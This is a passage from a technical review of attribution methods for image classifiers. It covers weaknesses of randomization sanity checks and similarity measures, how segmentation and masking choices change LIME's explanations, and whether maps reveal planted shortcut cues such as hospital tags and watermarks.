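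They designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of an image than a random one. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. Both were 99% accurate. In another task, they placed two small photographs together, one from each of two groups of classes, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to classify only the object from the first group. Its accuracy was about 77%. For a pair with an espresso and a baboon, the fine-tuned network's map marked only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of the network before fine-tuning marked both.

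The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks and highlighted the correct object. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Their evidence is example maps without similarity scores, so it is hard to say how often guided backpropagation succeeds. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) offers some support, since every method it compared passed full randomization on a synthetic dataset.

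Guided backpropagation could not separate four ImageNet classes in the grids of Rao and colleagues, but those networks were trained for a different task. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has to respond to all four photographs in a grid. By contrast, fine-tuning could make the ResNet-18 stop responding to baboons altogether, and guided backpropagation can show the result. The method's maps can therefore depend on training, but they remain a poor guide to why a network chose one class over another.

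### Noise and the measure of similarity

The choice of measure can also change the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of image classifier and found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some of the 2018 measures distinguished trained networks from randomized ones even when their maps looked nearly the same.

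Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify a more basic problem, which is that noise gets an excellent score. They analyze the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures from 2018. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that returned random scores would therefore pass easily. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since two unrelated random orders have a correlation of zero.

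The plain gradient's near-zero similarity after randomization is partly a sign of instability, because its maps are noisy and change considerably even when the weights stay the same. *Playing the Network Backward* tested robustness on 200 photographs and found that slight changes to the image altered the plain gradient's maps on ViT-B/16 about twice as much as SmoothGrad's (1.290 and 0.597, where lower is more stable). The plain gradient's lower similarity after randomization on VGG-16 (0.013, compared with 0.084 for SmoothGrad) is therefore no evidence that it is the better method.

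Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers have been randomized. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a correct map leaves the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to remain influential. If one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group contributes more to a positive signal in at most about 3% of cases under random weights. In a ResNet-34, randomizing one layer left many class scores similar because the network's shortcut connections carried information around it.

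This second argument doesn't account for high similarity at the end of the cascade, when the lower layers are random too, but the argument about noise applies at every stage.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks to show that randomization can mislead. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, input×gradient and integrated gradients in the randomization test, but clearly better than all three in the removal test, which replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. The removal test may have favored guided backpropagation, which tends to mark edges, because blurring changes a patch only if it contains fine detail. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which could have shown how much of the advantage came from marking edges.

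Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map. They recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Why passing doesn't mean finding the right region

A method that flips every plain gradient map from left to right would pass the randomization test whenever the plain gradient does, because flipping the maps doesn't change the rank correlation between those from the trained network and those from the random one. But if the classifier relies on a dog at the left edge of the photograph, the flipped map would highlight the right edge.

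Real methods show a similar separation on ViT-B/16. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both have rank correlations within 0.01 of zero, but SmoothGrad's top pixel falls on the object almost twice as often. The game-based method from the same study, with settings chosen for localization, has a rank correlation of 0.450, far higher than any method in the table above. It also puts the largest share of its attribution inside the object's outline. Ranking the methods by how much their maps changed would put it last and the plain gradient first.

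## Experiments that change only LIME's segmentation

LIME scores the segments it is given, so dividing the same photograph differently can change the map even if the classifier stays the same, as happened with the two ways of cutting the four-pixel image. Most of the comparisons so far ranked LIME against the gradient methods using a single segmentation, so its rank depends partly on that segmentation. Several studies have measured how large this effect is.

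### How the algorithms cut an image

The simplest segmentation is a grid. It divides the image into equal rectangles regardless of what they contain, so one cell may hold half a dog's ear and some grass. Most other algorithms used with LIME group pixels that look alike and lie close together.

Quickshift, the default segmentation algorithm in the LIME package, gives every pixel five coordinates, three for color and two for position. It estimates the density of points around each pixel and links the pixel to its nearest neighbor with a higher density. It then removes links longer than a set maximum, and each group of pixels that are still connected forms a superpixel. The user can change the maximum length and the width over which the algorithm estimates density, but not set the number of segments directly.

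SLIC, short for Simple Linear Iterative Clustering, starts from the number the user wants. For k segments in an image of N pixels, it places k centers on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k). Each pixel joins the nearby center with the smallest distance

D = √(c² + m² · (r/S)²)

where c is the difference in color, r is the distance in pixels and m sets the balance between them. The algorithm then moves each center to the average of its pixels and repeats. A large m gives compact, nearly square segments, while a small one lets them follow color edges. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 49 segments, the centers start 32 pixels apart.

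Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as its own segment and merges neighboring segments if the contrast across their border is small compared with the contrast inside them. A clear sky can end up as one segment and a patterned shirt as dozens, and the user has no direct control over the number or size of the segments. Watershed treats the image as a landscape in which edges are ridges, and floods it from a set of markers until the pools meet. Compact-Watershed also considers the distance from each marker, which produces small segments of similar size.

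*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) combines LIME with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a learned segmenter, which is a neural network trained to outline objects. The method prompts SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points, discards segments under 500 pixels and arranges the overlapping ones in a tree, so that the segment for a car contains those for its doors and windshield. LIME normally uses only the top level of the tree, where a whole airplane can be one segment. Pixels that belong to no segment join the nearest one.

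### What the number of segments changes

All pixels in a segment share one score, so LIME can't locate anything smaller than a segment. Knab and colleagues give the example of a horse–zebra hybrid that a classifier labels "zebra". LIME marks the whole animal when it uses segments from the top level of SAM's tree. Segments from the next level give a more useful answer because LIME then marks particular areas with zebra-like patterns.

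Finer segments make the coefficients harder to estimate. If LIME weights its n altered copies equally, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

2s / √(n − d − 1)

where d is the number of segments and s is the typical size of the part of the output that the linear model misses. With n = 1,000 and s = 0.1, the error is 0.0064 for 20 segments and 0.0071 for 200, which is hardly a difference. The coefficients themselves shrink much more. Suppose an object adds 0.5 to the output and covers a quarter of the picture. If its parts contribute equally and independently, each of its segments has a coefficient of 0.1 with 20 segments but only 0.01 with 200. That is barely above the error, so a second run may put the segments in a different order.

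The number of segments also affects how well a linear model can fit. Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector needs the whole shape to be visible. If the shape spreads over p segments and the copies have equal weights, the linear model explains a share

R² = p / (2ᵖ − 1)

of the variation in the output. This is 1 for one segment, 0.67 for two, 0.43 for three and 0.16 for five. The classifier is the same in every case. Coarse segments improve the fit because they keep the interactions between pixels inside a single segment, where the linear model doesn't have to represent them.

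Stability and fit are therefore easy to obtain. If the whole image is one segment, LIME returns the same coefficient on every run with an R² of 1, but the map is useless. A fair comparison of segmentation algorithms has to keep the number of segments about equal or find another way to separate the effect of their number from the effect of their shape.

### Quickshift on blood cells

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a ResNet50 to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. It reached 96% test accuracy. They chose 100 infected cells with a single visible sign of the parasite, and a person marked the sign in each. For the 85 cells the network labeled correctly, they compared LIME's top superpixel with the marked area using the Jaccard index (intersection over union).

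| Segmentation | Mean Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |

Quickshift with LIME's default settings matched the marked areas least, and Compact-Watershed matched them most. But Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm except the default Quickshift to maximize the same index, and they mention no separate images for the tuning. Tuning raised Quickshift's score by 0.37, four times the remaining gap between it and Compact-Watershed, so the table is better evidence against LIME's default settings than against Quickshift.

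The highest values also look too high for a Jaccard index. Parasites vary in shape, so a single ready-made superpixel is very unlikely to match the marked area almost perfectly in all 85 images. The calculation may also have counted the background that both maps leave blank as agreement. If a parasite covers 1% of the picture and LIME marks a different 1%, the true Jaccard index is 0, but the two maps agree on 98% of the pixels. Small segments would then score close to 1 wherever they lay, and Compact-Watershed makes very small ones. This is only a suspicion, but it is a reason not to rely on the order of the top algorithms.

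Schallner and colleagues warn that the ranking may not generalize. They expect Felzenszwalb's uneven segments to do better where the relevant features are large and irregular. A second case study, on stress in tobacco plants, might have tested this, but they abandoned it because the classifier's test accuracy was only 50%.

### The same number of segments, differently shaped

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared a 7-by-7 grid with SLIC set to 49 segments, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). They also varied the other steps of LIME-like methods, which gave over 300 combinations. They scored each map by removing pixels once from least to most important and once from most to least important, then subtracting the area under the second curve from the area under the first, so a higher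 score is better.

They also tried giving each pixel its own score. In their setup, hiding a segment changes its center most, and the change fades out around the border. A pixel's score can therefore be the average of nearby segments' scores, weighted by how strongly hiding each segment alters that pixel.

| Segmentation | LIME, one score per segment | LIME, one score per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 7-by-7 grid | 15.0 | 16.8 |
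| SLIC, about 49 segments | 17.4 | 18.2 |

(Percentages, averaged over networks, sampling schemes and numbers of copies.)

SLIC's advantage of 2.4 points can't come from having fewer segments, so following the edges in a picture seems to help. The advantage shrank to 1.4 points when the scores varied smoothly between pixels. Replacing LIME's linear fit with KernelSHAP's formula, RISE's formula or a simple average of output drops mattered less. With SLIC and one score per segment, all four results were between 17.1 and 18.0.

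The choice of altered copies mattered far more than any of this. LIME scored 24.1 with 400 random copies, but 15.6 with 400 copies that had nearly everything visible or nearly everything hidden. With only 50 random copies it scored 6.8, while two of the other formulas scored 16.0. A linear model with 49 coefficients and a constant has 50 unknowns, so it can match 50 outputs exactly, including noise and interactions. Pihlgren and Främling used ordinary least squares, and the ridge penalty in the LIME package should reduce this problem. Their title is right about segmentation and the formula, but sampling had the largest effect in their data.

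Knab and colleagues matched five segmentation algorithms so that each produced about 21 segments per image. They explained an EfficientNetB4's predictions on 100 pictures, almost all photographs, using 256 altered copies of each. An explanation consisted of at most three segments whose coefficients stood out clearly from the rest. The last column of the table uses the second level of SAM's tree, which splits the top-scoring objects into parts.

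| Measure | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed | SAM, finer parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same when only the marked segments remain (of 100) | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 | 63 |
| Prediction changes when the marked segments are gone (of 100) | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 | 45 |
| Size of the explanation (smaller is more compact) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
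| Variation of the coefficients over 16 runs | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

SAM's large gain is in the second row. If a dog is a single segment, deleting that segment removes the whole dog. If SLIC divides the dog among five segments, an explanation limited to three leaves part of the dog in the image, even when all five coefficients are accurate. SAM's explanations are also somewhat larger, so deleting them removes more of the picture. When SAM splits objects into parts, its lead over SLIC in this row falls from 33 images to 6, and SLIC does better in the other three rows. The benefit of learned segments therefore depends heavily on whether the object fits in one segment.

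The gain is smaller on other networks. In the removal test, SAM led SLIC by 16 images on a ResNet-101, by 8 on a vision transformer and by 3 on a ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network. SAM can also fail altogether. It returned a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as a single segment, whereas SLIC's segments still let LIME mark part of it.

In a survey, 87 people gave LIME's explanations an average rating of 4.16 out of 5 with SAM's segments, 3.25 with Felzenszwalb's and 1.99 with Quickshift's. These ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness because SAM outlines objects without using the classifier. Its segments look sensible whether or not LIME's coefficients for them are right.

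### Text boxes on scanned documents

Scanned pages are mostly white paper with small dark marks, so color similarity is a poor guide to where one piece of content ends, unlike in photographs, which usually contain objects with visible edges. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on such pages, using a ResNet-50 classifier trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and often confuse the network.

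They compared Quickshift and SLIC with segments based on optical character recognition software, which finds text on a page and draws a box around each piece. They also tried a plain grid, and grids that fill the space around the boxes. They blacked out hidden segments and varied the number of altered copies from 100 to 8,000.

Consistency is the average rank correlation between the coefficients from repeated runs on one page. R² measures how well the linear model fits. Insertion restores whole regions in order of their coefficients, and deletion hides them in that order. Lower deletion scores are better.

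| Segmentation | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid, no boxes | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
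| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

(The paper's text gives the plain grid a deletion score of 0.389 and swaps the deletion scores of Quickshift and SLIC. The values here are those in its results table.)

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segments aligned with a document's structure give more stable and faithful explanations. Text boxes alone beat both superpixel algorithms in every column, but it is less clear whether the alignment is the reason.

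### Fewer regions or better ones

The plain grid has only 16 cells and is placed without regard to the text, yet it has the highest consistency in the table and also scores better than SLIC on R² and insertion. Adding the text boxes to this grid makes all four scores worse, though deletion only slightly. With a 10×10 grid around the boxes, the scores are nearly the same as SLIC's. As the grid around the boxes gets finer, consistency falls from 0.875 to 0.615. Most of the gain in consistency therefore seems to come from having fewer regions.

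Telnoff and colleagues found the same pattern across individual pages. The more segments a page had, the more slowly its coefficients settled as the number of copies grew. Their measure may exaggerate the problem for users, because a rank correlation over all segments gives the order of a hundred irrelevant segments as much weight as the order of the few at the top. A page with low consistency could still have a stable top five.

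R² is a poor guide here because overfitting can raise it. Even if the output were unrelated to the d segments, an unpenalized linear model fitted to n copies would have an R² of about d/(n − 1), or 0.3 for 300 segments and 1,001 copies. This could explain why Quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC despite its much lower consistency, and why R² rises slightly from the 10×10 to the 30×10 grid while consistency drops.

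Much of the text boxes' advantage over SLIC may come from leaving the paper white. With text boxes only, the rest of the page belongs to no segment, so LIME presumably never hides it. Insertion then starts from white paper with black boxes, whereas it starts from solid black for segmentations that cover the whole page. Making the rest of the page one more segment, with the boxes unchanged, lowers the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raises the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359. LIME's usual fill, each segment's average color, would also have left blank paper white, but this study did not try it.

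Better regions do seem to matter for finding something small. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code that reveals the category, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which such codes affected 25 to 50% of predictions. They checked 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so a user who looked only at the top segments would have missed it.

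A 4×4 grid couldn't have isolated the code either, because each cell covers a sixteenth of the page. This segmentation has the most consistent coefficients, but it is too coarse to reveal this shortcut or other evidence this small.

Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC keeps LIME from finding the code because it merges the code with the blank paper around it, which dilutes the score, but that can't be the whole explanation. A LIME coefficient estimates the effect of hiding a segment, not an average over its pixels, so a segment that contains the whole code plus some blank paper should keep the code's full effect. SLIC could do more harm by splitting the code between segments, since each extra piece can halve a coefficient. Black patches on white paper may also have given other segments large coefficients.

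The count is also limited to the 15 pages where the text boxes succeeded, so it leaves out any page where only SLIC ranked the code highly. Covering the code on each page and rerunning the classifier would show directly how often the code decided the label.

### When the segments themselves change

Repeated runs on one image use the same superpixels, so they disagree because the altered copies are chosen at random. Knab and colleagues tested SLICE, a variant of LIME designed for stability, on 50 images and counted how many segments changed sign between repetitions. The average was 2.6 with SAM and 31.3 with Quickshift, but these figures should be compared with caution because Quickshift had produced more segments that could change.

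A slight change to the image causes a different kind of instability, because the algorithm may then draw different superpixels. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline important areas by hand before an algorithm subdivides them. Hryniewska et al. added increasing noise to ten pictures of handwritten digits. Under strong noise, the maps with a hand-drawn outline around the digit changed less than LIME's. Ten very simple images are modest evidence, and keeping one border fixed was almost bound to help.

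Manual outlines also reflect the user's expectations. Hryniewska and colleagues point out that someone who overlooks a lesion on a medical image won't outline it. LIME could then merge the lesion with healthy tissue.

### What to put in place of a hidden segment

When LIME removes a segment, it has to fill the space with something. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tried to avoid the fill with a technique they call layer masking. At each layer of the network, it extends the visible part of the image slightly past its border by averaging neighboring values, so the filters don't detect an artificial edge there. The network's final average includes only visible positions.

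They ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with 512 photographs, three segmentations and three ways of hiding a segment. For their masking experiments, they had tuned Quickshift and SLIC to produce about 196 segments per image, the number in a grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares. They measured the network's accuracy after replacing LIME's top 20 segments with gray (lower is better) and the cosine similarity between LIME's scores and the outline of the object (higher is better).

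| How LIME hides segments | Accuracy left: Quickshift | Accuracy left: squares | Accuracy left: SLIC | Match: Quickshift | Match: squares | Match: SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.740 | 0.138 | 0.020 | 0.092 |
| Gray | 0.348 | 0.609 | 0.574 | 0.231 | 0.078 | 0.171 |
| Layer masking | 0.229 | 0.334 | 0.406 | 0.324 | 0.250 | 0.280 |

The fill had a larger effect than the segmentation. Replacing black with layer masking improved the match with the outline by 0.19 to 0.23, while going from the worst segmentation to the best improved it by 0.07 to 0.15. Layer masking scored best in every column, including the removal test, which replaced segments with gray and so might have favored LIME's gray version.

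Quickshift is the best segmentation in every row, the reverse of its ranking on blood cells and documents. Its segments vary in size, so its top 20 may cover more of the picture than 20 squares do, which would help in the removal test. Still, the result is evidence against Quickshift being unsuitable for LIME in general. Its poor results elsewhere may be due more to its default settings, or to the images being pages of text, than to the algorithm.

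Part of the apparent effect of segment shape comes from how the hidden segments are filled. Networks often label an image covered in scattered black squares as a maze or a crossword puzzle. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid segments in random order and measured the area under the accuracy curve. When they filled the hidden segments with black, the area was 0.395 for Quickshift, 0.347 for SLIC and 0.181 for squares. With layer masking, it was between 0.54 and 0.58 for all three.

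When a segment follows an object's outline exactly, hiding it can leave a silhouette that still identifies the object. The network may still classify a black hole in the shape of sunglasses as sunglasses, so hiding the segment lowers the output less than it should. Learned segmenters such as SAM are the most likely to produce such holes. Layer masking reduces this problem, but it needs access to the layers of a convolutional network, so LIME is then limited to classifiers of that type.

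Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, treat the classifier as a black box and fill the removed regions with plausible content from an inpainter, a neural network trained for this task. They call this version of LIME "LIME-G" and run it with 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies. One of their photographs shows why the fill matters. The classifier's probability for "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.003 when gray covered parts of the background and left the car in view. LIME would attribute most of that drop to the background.

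To check whether inpainting removes an object, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs and classified the results with another network. The network's label was still correct in 26.4% of cases after blurring, 13.3% with gray, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Inpainting thus removed more evidence than blur or gray but less than noise, though its pictures looked far more natural. They report that adding the inpainter to LIME and two other methods gave maps that were at least as accurate and less sensitive to settings.

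LIME is hard for an inpainter because it hides about half of the picture at once. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid only the background, the inpainter filled it with feathers and beaks copied from the bird. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that an inpainter may also restore a dog's snout from the rest of its face. The classifier's output would then hardly change, and LIME would give the snout a low score even if the classifier depends on it.

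### Gradients pooled over segments

If segments help LIME, they might help the gradient methods too. XRAI, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses integrated gradients to score several overlapping sets of superpixels and combines the results. It widens each superpixel by five pixels so that the edges of an object fall inside. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, use a simpler scheme based on guided backpropagation. They take the largest absolute value across the three color channels at each pixel and average these values over each SLIC superpixel:

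Eᵢ = (1/|Rᵢ|) · Σ Mₚ over the pixels p in Rᵢ

Here M is the guided map, Rᵢ is a superpixel and |Rᵢ| is its number of pixels. SWAG needs only one forward and one backward pass. The usual number of superpixels is 300.

Hartley and colleagues also use the gradients in the segmentation itself. One version adds the difference in gradient values to SLIC's distance, and another uses it in place of the color difference. This addresses the objection that superpixels follow the edges in a picture regardless of what the classifier uses.

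Hartley and colleagues ran the deletion test with VGG16 and ResNet50 on ImageNet and on three image collections, one each of birds, dogs and flowers. Some version of SWAG beat LIME, XRAI, RISE and Grad-CAM in every combination of network and dataset except ResNet50 on dogs, where LIME did well. They suggest that LIME's larger segments matched a dog's head, while SWAG concentrated on the eyes and mouth.

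On this test, LIME's advantage disappears when a gradient method uses segments too. But the two methods didn't use the same segments, and deletion favors SWAG in two ways. Each step removes 1,792 pixels, or about eleven of SWAG's 300 superpixels, which can be scattered across the image and disrupt it more than one solid patch does. The test also favors ranking segments by their effect per pixel. Suppose hiding a segment of 1,000 pixels lowers the output by 0.4 and hiding one of 200 pixels lowers it by 0.2. LIME ranks the larger segment first, but removing the smaller one first makes the output fall faster per pixel. SWAG's average is already a score per pixel, so dividing LIME's coefficients by segment size would have made the comparison fairer.

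SmoothGrad's results against LIME on equal cells and squares support the same conclusion and are less affected by this bias. Neither test used superpixels for the gradients, so they don't show how SmoothGrad or integrated gradients would compare with LIME on exactly the same segments.

The signs of the pixel attributions probably matter in such a comparison. SWAG takes absolute values before averaging, so it loses the noise cancellation that made spatial smoothing useful for integrated gradients. Averaging also can't make guided backpropagation more sensitive to the class, so SWAG with ordinary SLIC superpixels should rank a photograph's segments in nearly the same order for every label.

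## Planted shortcuts and experiments with users

People often use attribution maps to check whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. To test whether the maps can reveal this, researchers plant a shortcut. They add a cue to the training images that predicts the class, train a network on them and confirm that it relies on the cue. Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves in the snow was an early example.

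A map is useful here only if it marks the cue, the user notices the mark, and the user then judges the classifier more accurately. A map can mark the cue and still fail at the later steps.

### Birds on sky, dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training set on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. Given pictures of empty sky or bamboo, the trained network labelled 97% of them with the animal paired with that background, so it had clearly learned the shortcut.

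They compared maps from 15 methods with two masks. One of the methods was LIME, with 50 segments and 1,000 altered copies. The ideal mask gives every background pixel the highest score and every animal pixel zero. The adjusted mask is the ideal mask multiplied by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. They measured similarity with SSIM, on which identical maps score 1.

| Method | Match with ideal mask | Match with adjusted mask |
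|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Input×gradient | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the planted background. Integrated gradients matches the ideal mask best of these methods, but input×gradient does almost as well, so averaging gradients along the path seems to add little. LIME scores slightly below the plain gradient on one mask and above it on the other.

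These scores are weaker evidence than they look. A map that gave every pixel the highest score would match the ideal mask everywhere except on the animal. If the animal covered a quarter of the picture, this map would score about 0.75, more than any method in the table. Scores against the adjusted mask have a different problem, because SSIM rates two nearly blank maps as similar even if their faint patterns are unrelated. With the usual constant of 0.0009, two unrelated patches that each have a variance of 0.0001 score 0.0009 / 0.0011, or 0.82, on the factor that compares their patterns. An almost blank map could therefore produce both of VarGrad's scores.

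The table also lacks a comparison with a network that had not learned the shortcut, so it is unclear whether the maps mark the background because the network relies on it or would mark any sky regardless.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses the same kind of test. In one of its examples, integrated gradients mark both an airplane and the sky behind it, while a smoothed and squared version marks the sky. Either map could be right, depending on how much the network uses the airplane as well as the sky.

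### Marks on a cue that the network ignores

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Among the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on those of children in the pre-puberty class.

They measured reliance on a cue directly by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the cue's class. They classified a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. The table shows how closely each method's maps of tagged images match a mask of the tag alone, again measured by SSIM.

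| Images | Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

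The maps highlight the tag in both kinds of network. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient even matches the tag slightly better in the normal networks. A user who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network relies on it.

Adebayo and colleagues note that guided backpropagation is best at marking a known cue but also the most prone to false alarms. It looks better when judged by the gap between the two kinds of network, which is 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 for guided backpropagation and 0.21, 0.06 and 0.02 for integrated gradients. By this measure, guided backpropagation separates the networks about as well as the other methods or better, although the gaps are small for all four.

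The background blur was harder to detect. Even in networks that relied on it, the match was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and image types. However, another table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is uncertain how badly the methods fail on blur.

The title refers to cues that the user doesn't know about. To imitate this situation, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from both kinds of network on images without the cue, reasoning that similar maps would give the user no warning. For networks trained with the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation but 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods. By their rule of thumb, most of the lower range counts as weak similarity, but they still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue.

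That conclusion is plausible, but the similarity scores don't establish it. Two normal networks might also produce different maps, and the published comparison doesn't report a score for such a pair. A user also has only one network, with no normal version to compare it with. If an X-ray has no tag, even a correct map may look normal, because the network has to use the bones. To find the shortcut, the user would need to have tagged images and look at their maps.

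### The watermark study

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how much a map depends on what the network learned about a cue. Using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, they trained small convolutional networks under three conditions. In the first, a watermark (a pale, translucent logo with text) appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, so it helped predict the class. It appeared on half of each in the second condition and on none in the third. For each condition, they trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data.

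The table shows how often a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, in percent.

| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first network had learned the shortcut, since its score fell by 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Clark and colleagues then computed maps for each test photograph with and without the watermark. They took absolute values and measured

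RIW = average score inside the watermark / average score over the whole image

where RIW stands for "relative importance on the watermark". The watermark's pixels make up 12% of the picture, so an RIW of 2 means that they receive 24% of the attribution.

The five methods were integrated gradients, DeconvNet, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that also uses noise. For every method and training condition, RIW was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it. The next table gives the percentage of the variation in RIW that each factor explains.

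| Factor | DeconvNet | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark present in the test image | 45 | 64 | 63 | 67 | 54 |
| Training condition, all three | 31 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Training condition, mostly on dogs or half of each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Whether the watermark predicted the class made almost no difference. A Laplace edge filter and the raw image, neither of which uses the network, showed a similar rise when the watermark was present. Varying the watermark's position gave equivalent results. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect conspicuous features of the test image, and that earlier successes may have involved cues that any edge filter would highlight.

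The 2% slightly understates the effect of training, because the calculation includes images without a watermark. For integrated gradients, the presence of the watermark explains 70% of the variation across the first two conditions, and the training condition accounts for about a fifteenth of the remaining 30%. The difference is consistent enough to show up in averages over many images, but far too small to help someone looking at one map.

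### Why the watermark gets a high score

Some of the attribution to the watermark may be correct. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean photographs and 84.7 when most of the dog photographs had a watermark. The photographs were otherwise the same, so the watermark must have changed the output, apparently by making dogs look less like dogs. A faithful map should show that influence even though the networks had never learned a shortcut.

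The second condition is better evidence against the maps, because those networks performed almost equally well on all three test sets. But even these networks might use the watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture, as with the suppressor variables in the tetromino images. The positive and negative contributions could then nearly cancel, which taking absolute values hides. With integrated gradients, completeness means that adding the watermark changes the sum of the signed scores by exactly the change in the network's output. The study did not use this sum, which could have distinguished a network that relies on the watermark from one that compensates for it.

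Multiplying by pixel values also favors a pale watermark. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the color encoding reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed equally well. But the watermark now lowered RIW for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε in every condition, and for integrated gradients in the two conditions with watermarks in training. It still raised RIW for DeconvNet and LRP-αβ.

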